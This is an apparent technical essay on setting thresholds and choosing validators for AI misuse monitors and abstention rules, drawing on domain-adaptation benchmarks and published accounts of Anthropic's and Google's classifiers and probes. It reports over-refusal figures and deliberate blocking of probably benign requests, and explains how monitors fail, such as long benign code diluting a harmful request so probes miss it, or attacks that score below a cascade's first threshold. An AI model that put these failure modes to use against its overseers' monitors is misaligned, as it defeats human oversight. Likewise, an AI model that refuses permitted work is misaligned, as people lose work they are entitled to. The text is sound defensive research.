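If the source contains no long prompts, their weight would be 0.8 divided by zero, so the rate on the target can't be estimated. A program may still return a weighted rate of 0.2%, which looks good, because each short prompt gets a weight of 0.2. The weights should average 1 over the source data, and an average of 0.2 means that the source covers only a fifth of the target traffic. It's worth checking this average before looking at the estimate.

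Having only a few long prompts in the source data is hardly better than having none. If 10 of 1,000 source prompts are long, each has a weight of 80, and each false alarm among them adds 8 percentage points to the estimate. Even if the detector's true false-alarm rate on long prompts is 8%, there is a 43% chance that it raises no alarm on any of the ten. The overall estimate is then about 0.2%, when the true rate is 6.6%.

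You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, use a general bound on this instability. When every loss is 0 or 1, a special case of the bound limits the variance of a single weighted loss to *d* − *R*<sup>2</sup>, where *R* is the target error rate and

$$d = \sum_x \frac{p_T(x)^2}{p_S(x)}.$$

In the example, *d* is 1.36 when half of the source prompts are long and 64 when only 1% are. Dividing the sample size by *d* roughly gives the number of unweighted cases the sample is equivalent to. The 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 735 unweighted cases when half are long and about 16 when 1% are.

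Real prompts differ in much more than length, and nobody knows their exact frequencies. A common solution is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and convert its probabilities into weights:

$$w(x) = \frac{n_S}{n_T}\cdot\frac{P(\text{target}\mid x)}{P(\text{source}\mid x)},$$

where *n*<sub>S</sub> and *n*<sub>T</sub> are the numbers of source and target inputs. With 1,000 of each, there would be 500 long source prompts and 800 long target prompts. The classifier should give a long prompt odds of 800 to 500 of coming from the target, which is the weight of 1.6 again.

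### Deep Embedded Validation

Deep Embedded Validation (DEV), which You and colleagues proposed, computes these weights from the candidate's internal features instead of the raw inputs. Adaptation makes the source and target features more alike, so extreme weights should be less common. DEV also adjusts the estimate with a control variate, a quantity that varies with the estimate and has a known true average. It uses the weights as the control variate because their true average is 1.

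If *L* stands for the weighted losses and *W* for the weights, the estimate is

$$\text{mean}(L) + \eta\,(\text{mean}(W) - 1), \qquad \eta = -\frac{\text{Cov}(L, W)}{\text{Var}(W)}.$$

To continue the example, suppose a sample of 2,000 benign source prompts happens to contain 1,100 long ones with 88 false alarms and 900 short ones with 9. With the correct weights of 1.6 and 0.4, the plain weighted estimate is (88 × 1.6 + 9 × 0.4)/2,000, or 7.2%. This is too high because the sample contains too many long prompts, which also makes the average weight 1.06 rather than 1. The covariance is 0.0368 and the variance 0.356, so η is −0.103. The correction is −0.103 × 0.06, or −0.6 points, which brings the estimate back to 6.6%.

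The method's weakness is that it divides by Var(*W*), so the estimate can become enormous when the variance is close to zero. This happens if adaptation makes the source and target features nearly indistinguishable, because the classifier then gives every source case almost the same weight. Musgrave and colleagues proposed a version called DEVN that rescales the weights to prevent such large estimates.

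A second problem, which is harder to fix, is that DEV assumes source and target cases with the same features are equally likely to be harmful. If a new attack produces the same features as ordinary benign prompts, DEV treats it as benign traffic that the source data already cover.

In You and colleagues' own experiments, DEV chose models almost as accurate as the oracle's. On VisDA, where a model learns from computer-generated images and must recognise objects in photographs, DEV's choice had an average accuracy of 72.4%, compared with 72.6% for the oracle's. Choosing by source accuracy gave 66.4%, and importance weighting with features from a pre-trained model gave 54.7%. DEV also came within half a point of the oracle in three further experiments. However, it had only 25 combinations of settings to choose from on VisDA. Later benchmarks had tens of thousands of candidates, and a single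 absurd score is enough to determine which one DEV chooses.

### How far validators fall short of the oracle

Published results in domain adaptation rarely reflect the performance lost by choosing a model without target labels. Musgrave and colleagues (2021) examined 49 conference papers, 35 of which had official code. The code for 33 of those 35 used target labels to select models. Six papers claimed to use reverse validation, importance weighting or DEV for selection, but the code for five of them used target labels and the code for the sixth used entropy.

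They then measured the loss on eleven image tasks, letting each validator choose among models from many algorithms at once. The table shows the chosen models' average target accuracy. The middle column excludes models with less than 98% of the unadapted model's source accuracy. The oracle's figures vary slightly because each validator had its own training runs.

| Validator | All models | Models with good source accuracy | Oracle |
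|---|---|---|---|
| Information maximisation | 68.2% | 68.7% | 82.6% |
| DEV | 3.1% | 67.5% | 82.4% |
| SND | 3.2% | 3.2% | 82.2% |

Discarding models that do badly on source data made DEV usable, and this precaution takes little effort with any validator. After the same filter, choosing the model with the lowest SND score worked better than choosing the one with the highest, and gave 63.8%.

The loss is smaller if developers choose the algorithm beforehand and use a validator only to choose its settings and checkpoints. The 2022 benchmark by Musgrave and colleagues contains a million checkpoints from ten algorithms on 31 tasks. The best validator for each algorithm fell 1.7 to 6.3 points short of the oracle on average, excluding one task with unusual results. The most accurate combination, the MCC algorithm with the ClassAMI validator, reached 68.6%, 2.3 points below the oracle. The researchers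 needed target labels to identify the best validators, so a developer who has to guess will probably lose more.

On the unusual task, recognising digits on colourful backgrounds, the models ClassAMI chose for one algorithm averaged 24.8% accuracy, compared with 57.6% for the unadapted model. ClassAMI had been the best validator for that algorithm on the other tasks.

The benchmark also shows why ordinary correlation is a poor way to judge a validator. On one task, a clustering score had a rank correlation of 0.585 with accuracy, even though the models it ranked highest were the least accurate. Musgrave and colleagues therefore used a weighted correlation, which gives more weight to candidates with high scores or high accuracy. The same validator's weighted correlation was 0.

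*Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (Ericsson, Li and Hospedales, 2023) compared 15 validators on 21 image tasks, with six algorithms that adapt using both source and target data. V-measure had the best average rank. Models selected using it averaged 66.3%, compared with 65.6% for source accuracy, 34.5% for SND and 69.9% for the oracle. Selection with the best validators also improved when they were computed on unlabelled target data held out from training, so a team with plenty of traffic should set some aside for validation.

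Ericsson and colleagues also tested models that adapt without access to source data. Many validators selected a badly adapted model even when the unadapted one was among the candidates. When an algorithm called SHOT adapted to everyday objects one batch at a time, the validator V-measure selected models with an average accuracy of 9.1%, compared with 57.0% for the unadapted model. A team can't rely on the validator to detect that adaptation has gone wrong.

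The evidence on data other than images supports different validators. *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 mostly simple adaptation methods on images, text, tables and brain signals, with 51 pairs of source and target. Reverse validation had the highest correlation with target accuracy, 0.71, followed by importance weighting at 0.56. DEV, SND and entropy had correlations of at most 0.06. But when either of the two best validators gave a score close to 1, accuracy could be anywhere between 50% and 100%. The correlations also pool all the data sets, so they may be partly due to every model doing well on easy data sets, which doesn't help in choosing between models on a hard one.

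The benefit of adaptation also varied. On newsgroup posts, the best methods raised accuracy from 59% to 97%. On Amazon reviews, no method beat the 70% accuracy of a model trained only on source data. Detecting phishing websites is perhaps the task most like safety monitoring. Training on source data alone gave 91% accuracy on that task, the best adaptation method gave 92%, and training on target labels gave 97%.

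In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) tested 13 validators in medicine, where a wrong choice could also do harm. They trained over 80,000 models to diagnose Alzheimer's disease, pneumonia or glaucoma on scans from a different hospital, scanner or group of patients, and compared the validators in eleven scenarios. Even the best validator for each scenario, picked using target labels, fell 6.4 points short of the oracle on average and 10.6 points short in the worst case.

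The best validator varied by scenario, and sometimes a validator tended to rank less accurate models higher. On one retinal task, BNM had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy for one algorithm's models and −0.42 for another's. Comparing models from different algorithms was harder still. On a brain-scan task, source performance had a correlation of 0.57 among one algorithm's models but −0.04 when Xiong and colleagues pooled the top models from every algorithm. This helps to explain the large losses in the 2021 study, which used validators to choose the algorithm too.

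No validator ranked first in all of these benchmarks. V-measure and reverse validation each ranked first in one, but Ericsson and colleagues did not test reverse validation, and SKADA-Bench did not include V-measure. For a safety monitor, the sensible default is to keep the unadapted detector unless a replacement scores better on several different validators and on the labelled source data.

Xiong and colleagues tried two ways of recovering the lost accuracy. One was to average the predictions of models that different validators had chosen. Mean accuracy was 78.0%, almost the same as the 78.2% from the best validator in hindsight, while the oracle reached 84.5%. Averaging can lower accuracy when too many of the models are poor. On one chest X-ray task, it gave 55.1% accuracy, while the best single model reached 82.9%.

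The other was to label a few target cases and choose the model that did best on them. With 25 labelled brain scans, or 5% of the validation images in the other scenarios, accuracy rose to 79.5%. With the fewest labels, 5 brain scans or 1% of the images, it was 74.8%, worse than averaging. Tran, Sohn and colleagues (2018), in *Gotta Adapt 'Em All*, had earlier used about five labelled images per class to select models that recognise cars in surveillance footage, because they knew of no unsupervised measure that tracked accuracy closely. Some researchers object that developers should use any target labels for training. For a safety monitor, I would keep them for evaluation, because they are the only direct check on its performance, and it is harder to set a threshold for a slightly better detector whose error rates are unknown.

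### Predicting accuracy from confidence or agreement

A validator only has to rank candidates, but an operator may also want to know how accurate the chosen one will be. The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence on target inputs, which is right only if the model is calibrated there, so that predictions made with 80% confidence, for example, are correct 80% of the time. Average thresholded confidence, the method from Garg and colleagues, relies on a weaker assumption. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases above it equals the source accuracy, then uses the share of target cases above it as the predicted target accuracy. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of source cases, and 10% of source cases have a confidence below 0.7. The threshold is then 0.7, and if 25% of target cases fall below it, the predicted accuracy is 75%.

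A third approach trains two models that differ only in their random seeds and estimates the error rate as the share of target inputs on which they disagree. It fails when both models make the same mistake. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between predicted and true accuracy for the three methods after Garg and colleagues calibrated the models on source data.

| Target data | Average confidence | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
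|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs and drawings from new sources | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| Living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

Thresholded confidence was the most accurate in every row, but its error nearly tripled when the known classes contained new kinds of animal. This change is similar to a new attack technique appearing within a known category of misuse. The error of 7.1 points on toxic comments is also far too large for a monitor of rare harm, which can miss every harmful case and still be 99% accurate.

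Agreement can rank models well even when it predicts their accuracy badly. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.979 between agreement and accuracy on RxRx1, a set of microscope images on which the models were badly calibrated. The correlation was lower, at 0.926, on ImageNet-R, where calibration was much better.

Another validator treats the candidates' combined prediction as the correct label and scores each candidate against it. In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025), the model this method chose for wildlife photographs was 0.9 points less accurate than the best candidate, while the model chosen by source accuracy was 9.8 points less accurate. The method relies on the candidates making different mistakes. If a team trains 200 probes on the same examples and nearly all miss a new attack, the combined prediction will be wrong and the few probes that recognise the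 attack will lose points.

How well a language model's abstention rule works depends heavily on the source of the confidence scores. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared several sources in five Qwen2.5 models on factual questions and mathematics problems. The confidence a model stated in words seemed well calibrated, but mainly because it stayed close to the model's average accuracy. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones, and its average confidence would not change if the questions became harder.

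Agreement among repeated answers had a larger calibration error than stated confidence but about twice the resolution, so it separated right answers from wrong ones much better. Stated confidence also depended heavily on wording, and scores from slightly different prompts barely correlated. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found only a weak match between stated and internal confidence across 30 models and ten tasks. Instruction-tuned models often remained overconfident.

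Unlabelled data can correct some of this overconfidence. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) adjusts a single number, the temperature, to bring a post-trained model's confidence closer to that of a pre-trained model, which is usually better calibrated. It uses only questions on which the two models give the same answer, because when they disagree, the pre-trained model's confidence often understates the post-trained model's accuracy.

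A second model can also be used to check individual answers. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, ran one language model's answer through another and measured how improbable the words were under the second model. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, this signal had an average AUROC of 0.73 for telling wrong answers from right ones, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own uncertainty. An abstention rule could use the signal as a score, but the operator would still need a threshold.

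### Rare harmful cases

Nearly all of these methods are designed for average accuracy, which is a poor measure of a monitor when harm is rare. Suppose 1% of prompts are harmful. One detector flags 0.5% of benign prompts and catches 40% of harmful ones, and another flags 1% and catches 90%. Both are 98.9% accurate, so even a validator that estimated accuracy perfectly would score them almost equally, although the second misses only a sixth as many harmful prompts.

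Importance weighting does not solve this, because harmful cases that make up 1% of the traffic get only about 1% of the total weight. Xiong and colleagues avoided part of the problem by measuring balanced accuracy, which gives the two classes equal importance. They did not establish whether validators can separately rank models by detection rate or false-positive rate.

The car-recognition study shows that high average accuracy can hide complete failure on some classes. The most accurate classifier that Tran and colleagues trained without labelled surveillance images was right on 84.2% of the surveillance test images, but on average it never predicted 10.4 of the 181 car models. Another version was right on 79.7% of images and never predicted two. If the car models were types of attack, choosing by average accuracy would select the detector that misses more types entirely.

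Labelling a small random sample is less useful here than in medicine. Between 14% and 73% of the cases in Xiong and colleagues' data sets had the disease. If 1% of traffic is harmful, a random sample of 25 prompts has a 22% chance of containing at least one harmful prompt, and finding 59 would take about 5,900 labels.

An operator who also has benign target data can make the comparison more relevant by setting each candidate's threshold to meet the same false-alarm limit on those data. They can then compare how many labelled harmful source cases each detector catches for each kind of attack. Two detectors with the same overall accuracy may differ widely in this comparison. Unlabelled traffic can help show which benign inputs are missing from the source data, but the comparison of detection rates still depends on real attacks resembling the labelled ones.

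## How Anthropic and Google set thresholds for misuse classifiers

Anthropic and Google have published accounts of how they tuned misuse classifiers for their chatbots. Both companies tuned on attacks that experts, red-teamers or language models wrote, together with benign prompts that stood in for those of future users. Anthropic then ran its classifiers on live traffic, so its papers also show how well the benign prompts predicted the refusal rate there.

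### Anthropic's first classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's method. Staff write a constitution, which lists harmful and harmless kinds of content, and a language model generates training examples of each. One classifier reads the user's request. Another scores the response as the model writes it, and stops the response as soon as the score passes a threshold.

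The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic put robustness first when it designed the classifiers and set their thresholds, and the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, which is far too much for a public product. Red-teamers spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours attacking it, and none of their reports contained even half-detailed answers to all ten test questions.

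An improved version refused 1.74%. It also blocked more of a sample of the red-teamers' prompts than the prototype had, but this comparison favours the new version because the red-teamers wrote them to get past the prototype. Better thresholds account for only part of the improvement, since Anthropic also greatly expanded the list of harmless content and trained on more varied data. In a related test, adding the examples of harmless content improved robustness by more than 40%. When a classifier scores harmless requests lower, developers can lower the threshold to catch more attacks without refusing more users.

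Sharma and colleagues give more detail about a system that covers only chemical weapons. It has one threshold for requests and one for responses. They tried many combinations of the two and kept the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts while meeting three limits:

- On WildChat conversations with several turns, the false-positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points above that of the model without classifiers.
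- On single-turn WildChat prompts, it could be at most 5%.
- On OR-Bench, the set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, it could rise by at most 5 points.

The limits apply to the whole system. This matters because two classifiers together can flag more benign cases than either does alone, as can Karne's pairs of monitors.

This method doesn't require an estimate of how common attacks are, but it depends on which attacks are in the tuning set. The finished system blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds missing from its training data, while the model alone blocked 14%. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds using attempts from the same collection, so the 95% may be slightly too high.

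Anthropic then tested the system on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Because that is a small number, the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. The result is close to the 0.5-point limit on multi-turn WildChat conversations and far below the two 5% limits, so WildChat gave a reasonable idea of the overall refusal rate.

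### What a public chat data set can stand in for

WildChat consists of real conversations with ChatGPT, so it is a sensible stand-in for ordinary requests to another general chatbot. Because it is public, developers can also compare classifiers on the same conversations. Like other stored traffic, though, it may contain a few unnoticed harmful requests.

An average over ordinary conversations can hide high error rates for small groups of users. Sharma and colleagues selected 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry. Claude refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, nine times the increase in refusals on Claude.ai as a whole. The classifiers also blocked harder academic questions more often, stopping 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions.

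The limits on WildChat could not have prevented a classifier from blocking many benign chemistry questions. If chemistry makes up 1% of conversations, a classifier can block half of them and still stay within a 0.5% limit overall. To protect chemists, developers need a separate limit on chemistry questions, which will probably mean a higher threshold and more missed attacks. A larger classifier can ease this tradeoff. When Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers of different sizes at the same level of robustness, the larger ones generally blocked fewer benign chemistry questions.

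OR-Bench partly fills the gap because it contains many prompts of the kind that trigger false positives. But its prompts are much harder than average, so the share a classifier flags there is a poor guide to how many live requests it will refuse.

### From WildChat to live traffic

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) described a second generation of the system. Its exchange classifier reads each response together with the request that led to it. To save computing power, the final version first checks exchanges with a probe on Claude's internal activations and sends only suspicious ones to a separate classifier.

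Anthropic tested the final version by shadow deployment, running it on live traffic and recording what it would have blocked without blocking anything. The test ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

Shadow deployment uses real traffic instead of a benign stand-in, and it requires no labels. If a system flags 0.05% of queries, at most 0.05% of traffic is wrongly flagged. Flags are also rare enough for staff to read a good sample and estimate how many are mistakes. But the test doesn't measure how many attacks the classifier missed, and because it blocks nobody, it cannot show how people will respond to being blocked.

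The table compares four systems. The vulnerabilities are attacks that got substantial answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Queries refused in live traffic | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
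| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the separate classifiers and the exchange classifier so that each system refused 0.1% of WildChat. In live traffic, the separate classifiers refused 0.073% and the exchange classifier 0.038%, so the WildChat rate was too high by factors of 1.4 and 2.6. The error went the other way for Karne's monitors, which flagged more prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M than in WildChat. An operator therefore can't use a fixed factor to convert a WildChat rate into a live one.

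Some of the difference between the systems may come from changes in what users asked for rather than from the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues say the live rates come from the first week after each system's deployment, so the systems handled traffic from different periods. They also report the final system's 0.05% as the rate for the month-long shadow run. A fairer comparison would run all four on the same week of traffic, which shadow deployment makes possible.

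Much of the fall that the paper emphasises, from 0.38% in the earlier study to 0.05%, could come from a change of unit. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, while Cunningham and colleagues counted queries. If a conversation contains five queries and each has an independent 0.076% chance of triggering a refusal, 0.38% of conversations will contain at least one refusal. The separate classifiers, which use the older design, also already refused only 0.073%, and the final system refused more than the two versions before it.

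The last column of the table is also weaker evidence than it looks. Red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in the final system in 198,000 attempts. If the system had been as easy to break as the separate classifiers, they would have found 3.7 on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The final system may well be more robust, but one vulnerability is too few to be sure.

### Thresholds in a cascade

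When a classifier that uses little compute passes suspicious cases to a better one, each needs its own threshold. The first can raise many false alarms because the second will check them, but any attack the first fails to pass on will reach the model. If the first passes on 95% of attacks and the second catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%.

For the version with a small and a larger classifier, Cunningham and colleagues set the small classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming, which sent about 10% of traffic to the larger classifier. They set the larger classifier's threshold separately, so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat. The benign WildChat data therefore determined how many users the system would refuse, and the recorded attacks determined how much computing it would need. If a new kind of attack scores below the small classifier's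 threshold, it never reaches the larger classifier, so the larger classifier can't catch it.

In the final system, the probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic. The system then averaged the scores of the probe and the separate classifier, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, and refused about one in 110 of these exchanges.

Cunningham and colleagues set the probe and the separate classifiers to each flag 0.1% of WildChat, but the probe by itself flagged more benign scientific requests than the classifiers did. As with chemistry questions, detectors set to the same overall rate can still flag a given group of users at different rates.

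### Google's weighted loss

The Google researchers who wrote *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Instead of setting a limit on false positives, they chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates:

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where *e*<sub>*i*</sub> is the error rate on data set *i*. The weight *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is 50 for false positives on ordinary benign traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on benign questions about security. The team wanted the probes almost never to flag ordinary users, but accepted occasional mistakes on security questions.

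Suppose there is one data set of each kind, and a developer is choosing between three thresholds.

| Threshold | Ordinary prompts flagged | Security questions flagged | Attacks missed | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 30% | 4% | 3.2% |
| Middle | 0.5% | 15% | 10% | 1.8% |
| High | 0.1% | 5% | 30% | 2.9% |

The middle threshold has a loss of (50 × 0.5 + 2 × 15 + 5 × 10)/57, or 1.8%, so the developer should choose it. The high threshold flags fewer benign prompts of both kinds but misses too many attacks.

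One extra percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. Because attacks are much rarer than ordinary requests, this weighting doesn't treat a single false positive as ten times as bad as a single miss. If one request in a thousand is an attack, the weighting is right when a miss does about 100 times as much harm as a false positive, and if one in ten thousand is, when it does about 1,000 times as much.

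The team first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but raised it to 5 because the probes missed too many. For the probe they eventually selected, the change lowered the miss rate on short attacks from 16.7% to 8.6% and raised the false-positive rate on ordinary short prompts from 0.2% to 0.7%. They had also tried strict limits on false positives, as Anthropic used, but found the results confusing because a tiny change in the false-positive rate could decide whether a probe passed. A weighted loss avoids such jumps, but it doesn't guarantee that the false-positive rate stays below any particular level.

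### Validation data and test data

The researchers deliberately chose the threshold on data unlike the test data. All nine kinds of data in the table were in the test.

| Data | In training | Used to choose the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Yes | Yes |
| Short benign security questions | Yes | No |
| Benign security conversations with several turns | Yes | No |
| Long benign prompts | No | No |
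| Short attacks | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Yes | No |
| Long attacks | No | No |
| Known jailbreaks | No | No |
| Attacks from automated red-teaming | No | No |

According to this table, the weight of 2 for security questions was used only in the test and did not affect the threshold. An appendix to the paper also lists counts of validation examples for long prompts, multi-turn attacks, jailbreaks and automated red-teaming, so the team may have used more kinds of data than the main text indicates.

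Even the ordinary prompts changed, from non-coding prompts in validation to only coding prompts in testing. This is a milder version of holding out whole sources.

The selected probe missed 8.6% of short attacks, 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks from automated red-teaming. An operator who looked only at the short attacks would have greatly underestimated how often it missed the other two kinds.

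### Failure on long inputs

The biggest failures came on long prompts. The team made the benign ones by surrounding ordinary coding questions with whole collections of code, and made long attacks in a similar way. The benign prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Short benign prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
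| Linear, averaged over tokens | 1.1% | 13.7% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 1.1% | 9.5% | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 0.7% | 8.6% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 9.4% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The linear probe averages the scores of all tokens, so a long stretch of harmless code can hide a short harmful request. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 3 each and harmless tokens score −1 each. The average is 1 with 100 harmless tokens, but almost exactly −1 with 900,000. The attention probe takes a weighted average that gives more weight to the tokens it treats as important, but hundreds of thousands of slightly relevant tokens can still outweigh a few important ones.

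A MultiMax probe takes the highest token score from each of several heads (separate scoring rules) and adds these scores. Harmless text can't dilute the highest scores, but long benign prompts cause more false alarms, as with any monitor that a single token can trigger. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering an alarm, the false-positive rate is 0.1% for a 1,000-token prompt and 59% for a 900,000-token prompt.

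The selected probe takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages as its score. A single odd token has less influence than in MultiMax, and harmless text outside the window can't lower the score of a harmful request.

On short prompts, the attention probe and the 20-head MultiMax probe missed about the same share of attacks and flagged few ordinary prompts, so that data would have given developers little warning of how the probes failed on long prompts. Testing on long benign prompts would have revealed the MultiMax probe's false positives, but would have made the attention probe look perfect, since it flagged none of them. Developers needed to test on long attacks to discover that the attention probe missed 88% of them.

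Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the memory of the chips that trained the probes, so the team had to keep moving data in and out. Testing a finished probe on long prompts is much easier, and the team spread that work over many ordinary processors. A developer who can't afford to train on long prompts can still include some in the validation set to reject probes that miss misuse or flag harmless prompts.

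### Choosing between random seeds

A probe's performance also depends on the random seed used to start its training. The Google team trained each type of probe from 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest weighted loss on the validation data. They compared it with the median seed and with an oracle's choice.

Across ten types of probe, the average test loss was 0.049 for the median seed, 0.041 for the seed chosen using validation data, and 0.028 for the best seed. Choosing the seed this way therefore achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over the median. For one type, the chosen seed had a loss of 0.045 and the best had 0.022. For another, the chosen seed was slightly worse than the median.

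The oracle's figures are slightly too optimistic, because the best of 100 seeds on a particular test set is partly the best by luck. Even so, the researchers think a better mix of validation data might bring the choice of seed closer to the oracle's. The type of probe mattered much more than the seed. When median seeds were compared, the best type had less than half the loss of the linear probe.

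The team also tried two thresholds, so that the probe decided alone only when its score was very low or very high. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, judged the prompts in between. When Gemini handled about 8% of prompts, the combination had a lower test error than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of error were wide. Using two thresholds makes the exact placement of each less important, but it can't help with a long attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless.

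### Safety margins in Anthropic's 2026 models

Anthropic's more recent documents describe its thresholds mostly in words. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably benign. It calls these requests the safety margin, and for Claude Fable 5, released in June, it made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch.

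Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Its classifiers are meant to block the first two, prohibited uses and high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, and to allow a third, clearly benign work such as debugging. The fourth group, low-risk work that mostly helps defenders, falls in between, and Anthropic still blocks a large fraction of it as part of the safety margin. A user may consider such a block a false positive even though Anthropic intended it, so any false-positive rate for these classifiers depends on how whoever measures it labels this group.

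Anthropic has since changed the classifiers as well as the margin. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, but also flags benign coding and debugging more often.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked so that it could release the model without waiting for a more precise classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that by August, staff had rewritten the constitution to describe benign uses in detail and retrained the classifier. As a result, the system sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model in Anthropic's tests. Raising the old classifier's threshold would also have let more questions through, but these would probably have included dangerous ones.

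As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for requests that its classifiers block before any output in three categories: biology, copying of the model, and development of advanced language models. It chose these categories because their classifiers have its lowest false-positive rates. Users don't pay for such blocks in other categories, including cybersecurity.

According to the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the model's cybersecurity safeguards because the model is better at hacking. Anthropic reports that the safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but trigger more often than Claude Opus 5's. The summary gives no threshold or false-positive rate. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator thezvi reports that Opus 5's safety classifiers triggered 5% of the time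 on the FrontierBench benchmark, down from 42%.

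## Setting rules for abstaining and asking for help

An abstention rule should catch the questions that a particular system would get wrong, so the right decisions depend on how competent that system is in the target conditions. This differs from misuse monitoring, where the requests to be caught are harmful whichever model receives them. A small model may need to abstain on a question that a larger one should answer, and retraining a model changes both which cases it should decline and the scores those cases receive.

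The cost of help also affects the threshold. Suppose a system succeeds at a task with probability *q*, an expert succeeds with probability *e*, and asking the expert costs a fraction *c* of what a success is worth. The system should ask when

$$q < e - c.$$

If the expert succeeds 95% of the time and the penalty for asking for help is 0.15, the system should ask whenever its own chance of success is below 80%. If the penalty is 0.4, it should ask only when that chance is below 55%. Chow's rule is the case where the expert always succeeds (*e* = 1).

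Operators often have a fair idea of *e* and *c*, but *q* is much harder to know in unfamiliar conditions. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. A neural network sees an image of a digit and earns 1 point for naming it correctly, nothing for a mistake and 0.25 points for asking for help, so it should ask when its chance of being right is below 25%. When the researchers showed the trained network pictures of clothing, it asked for help less than 2% of the time, although no digit could be the right answer.

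They then trained many networks on the same digits and chose actions that would do well even if the most pessimistic of 20 randomly drawn networks was right. This policy asked for help on 89% of clothing images when they optimised it for one image at a time, and on only 2% of ordinary digits. When it had to handle all the clothing images at once, it asked for help on 29% of them.

### A calibrator trained on another unfamiliar domain

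Developers can also learn when a system fails by testing it on unfamiliar data they do have. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a language model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The model answered 81% of new SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18% to 48% of questions in five other data sets, which included news stories and trivia.

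They treated one of the five data sets as known to the developer and another as the unknown target, and repeated this for all 20 ordered pairs. For each pair, they trained a calibrator, a separate classifier that predicts whether the model's answer is correct. It was a random forest that used the lengths of the passage and the answer, and the model's five highest probabilities. They trained it on an equal mix of SQuAD and the known data set, and tested the system on an equal mix of SQuAD and the unknown one. The table shows the share of test questions that the system could answer with 80% or 90% accuracy.

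| Confidence score | Answered at 80% accuracy | Answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| The same, with the model also trained on the known data set | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the known data set | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The model was right on about 60% of the test questions. With a perfect ranking, it could answer all of those and then add wrong answers until they made up 20% of the total, so it would answer 75% of the questions. The calibrator closed about 30% of the gap between the share answered using the model's own probability and this limit. Most of that gain came from training a calibrator at all, and the second data set added 2.4 points.

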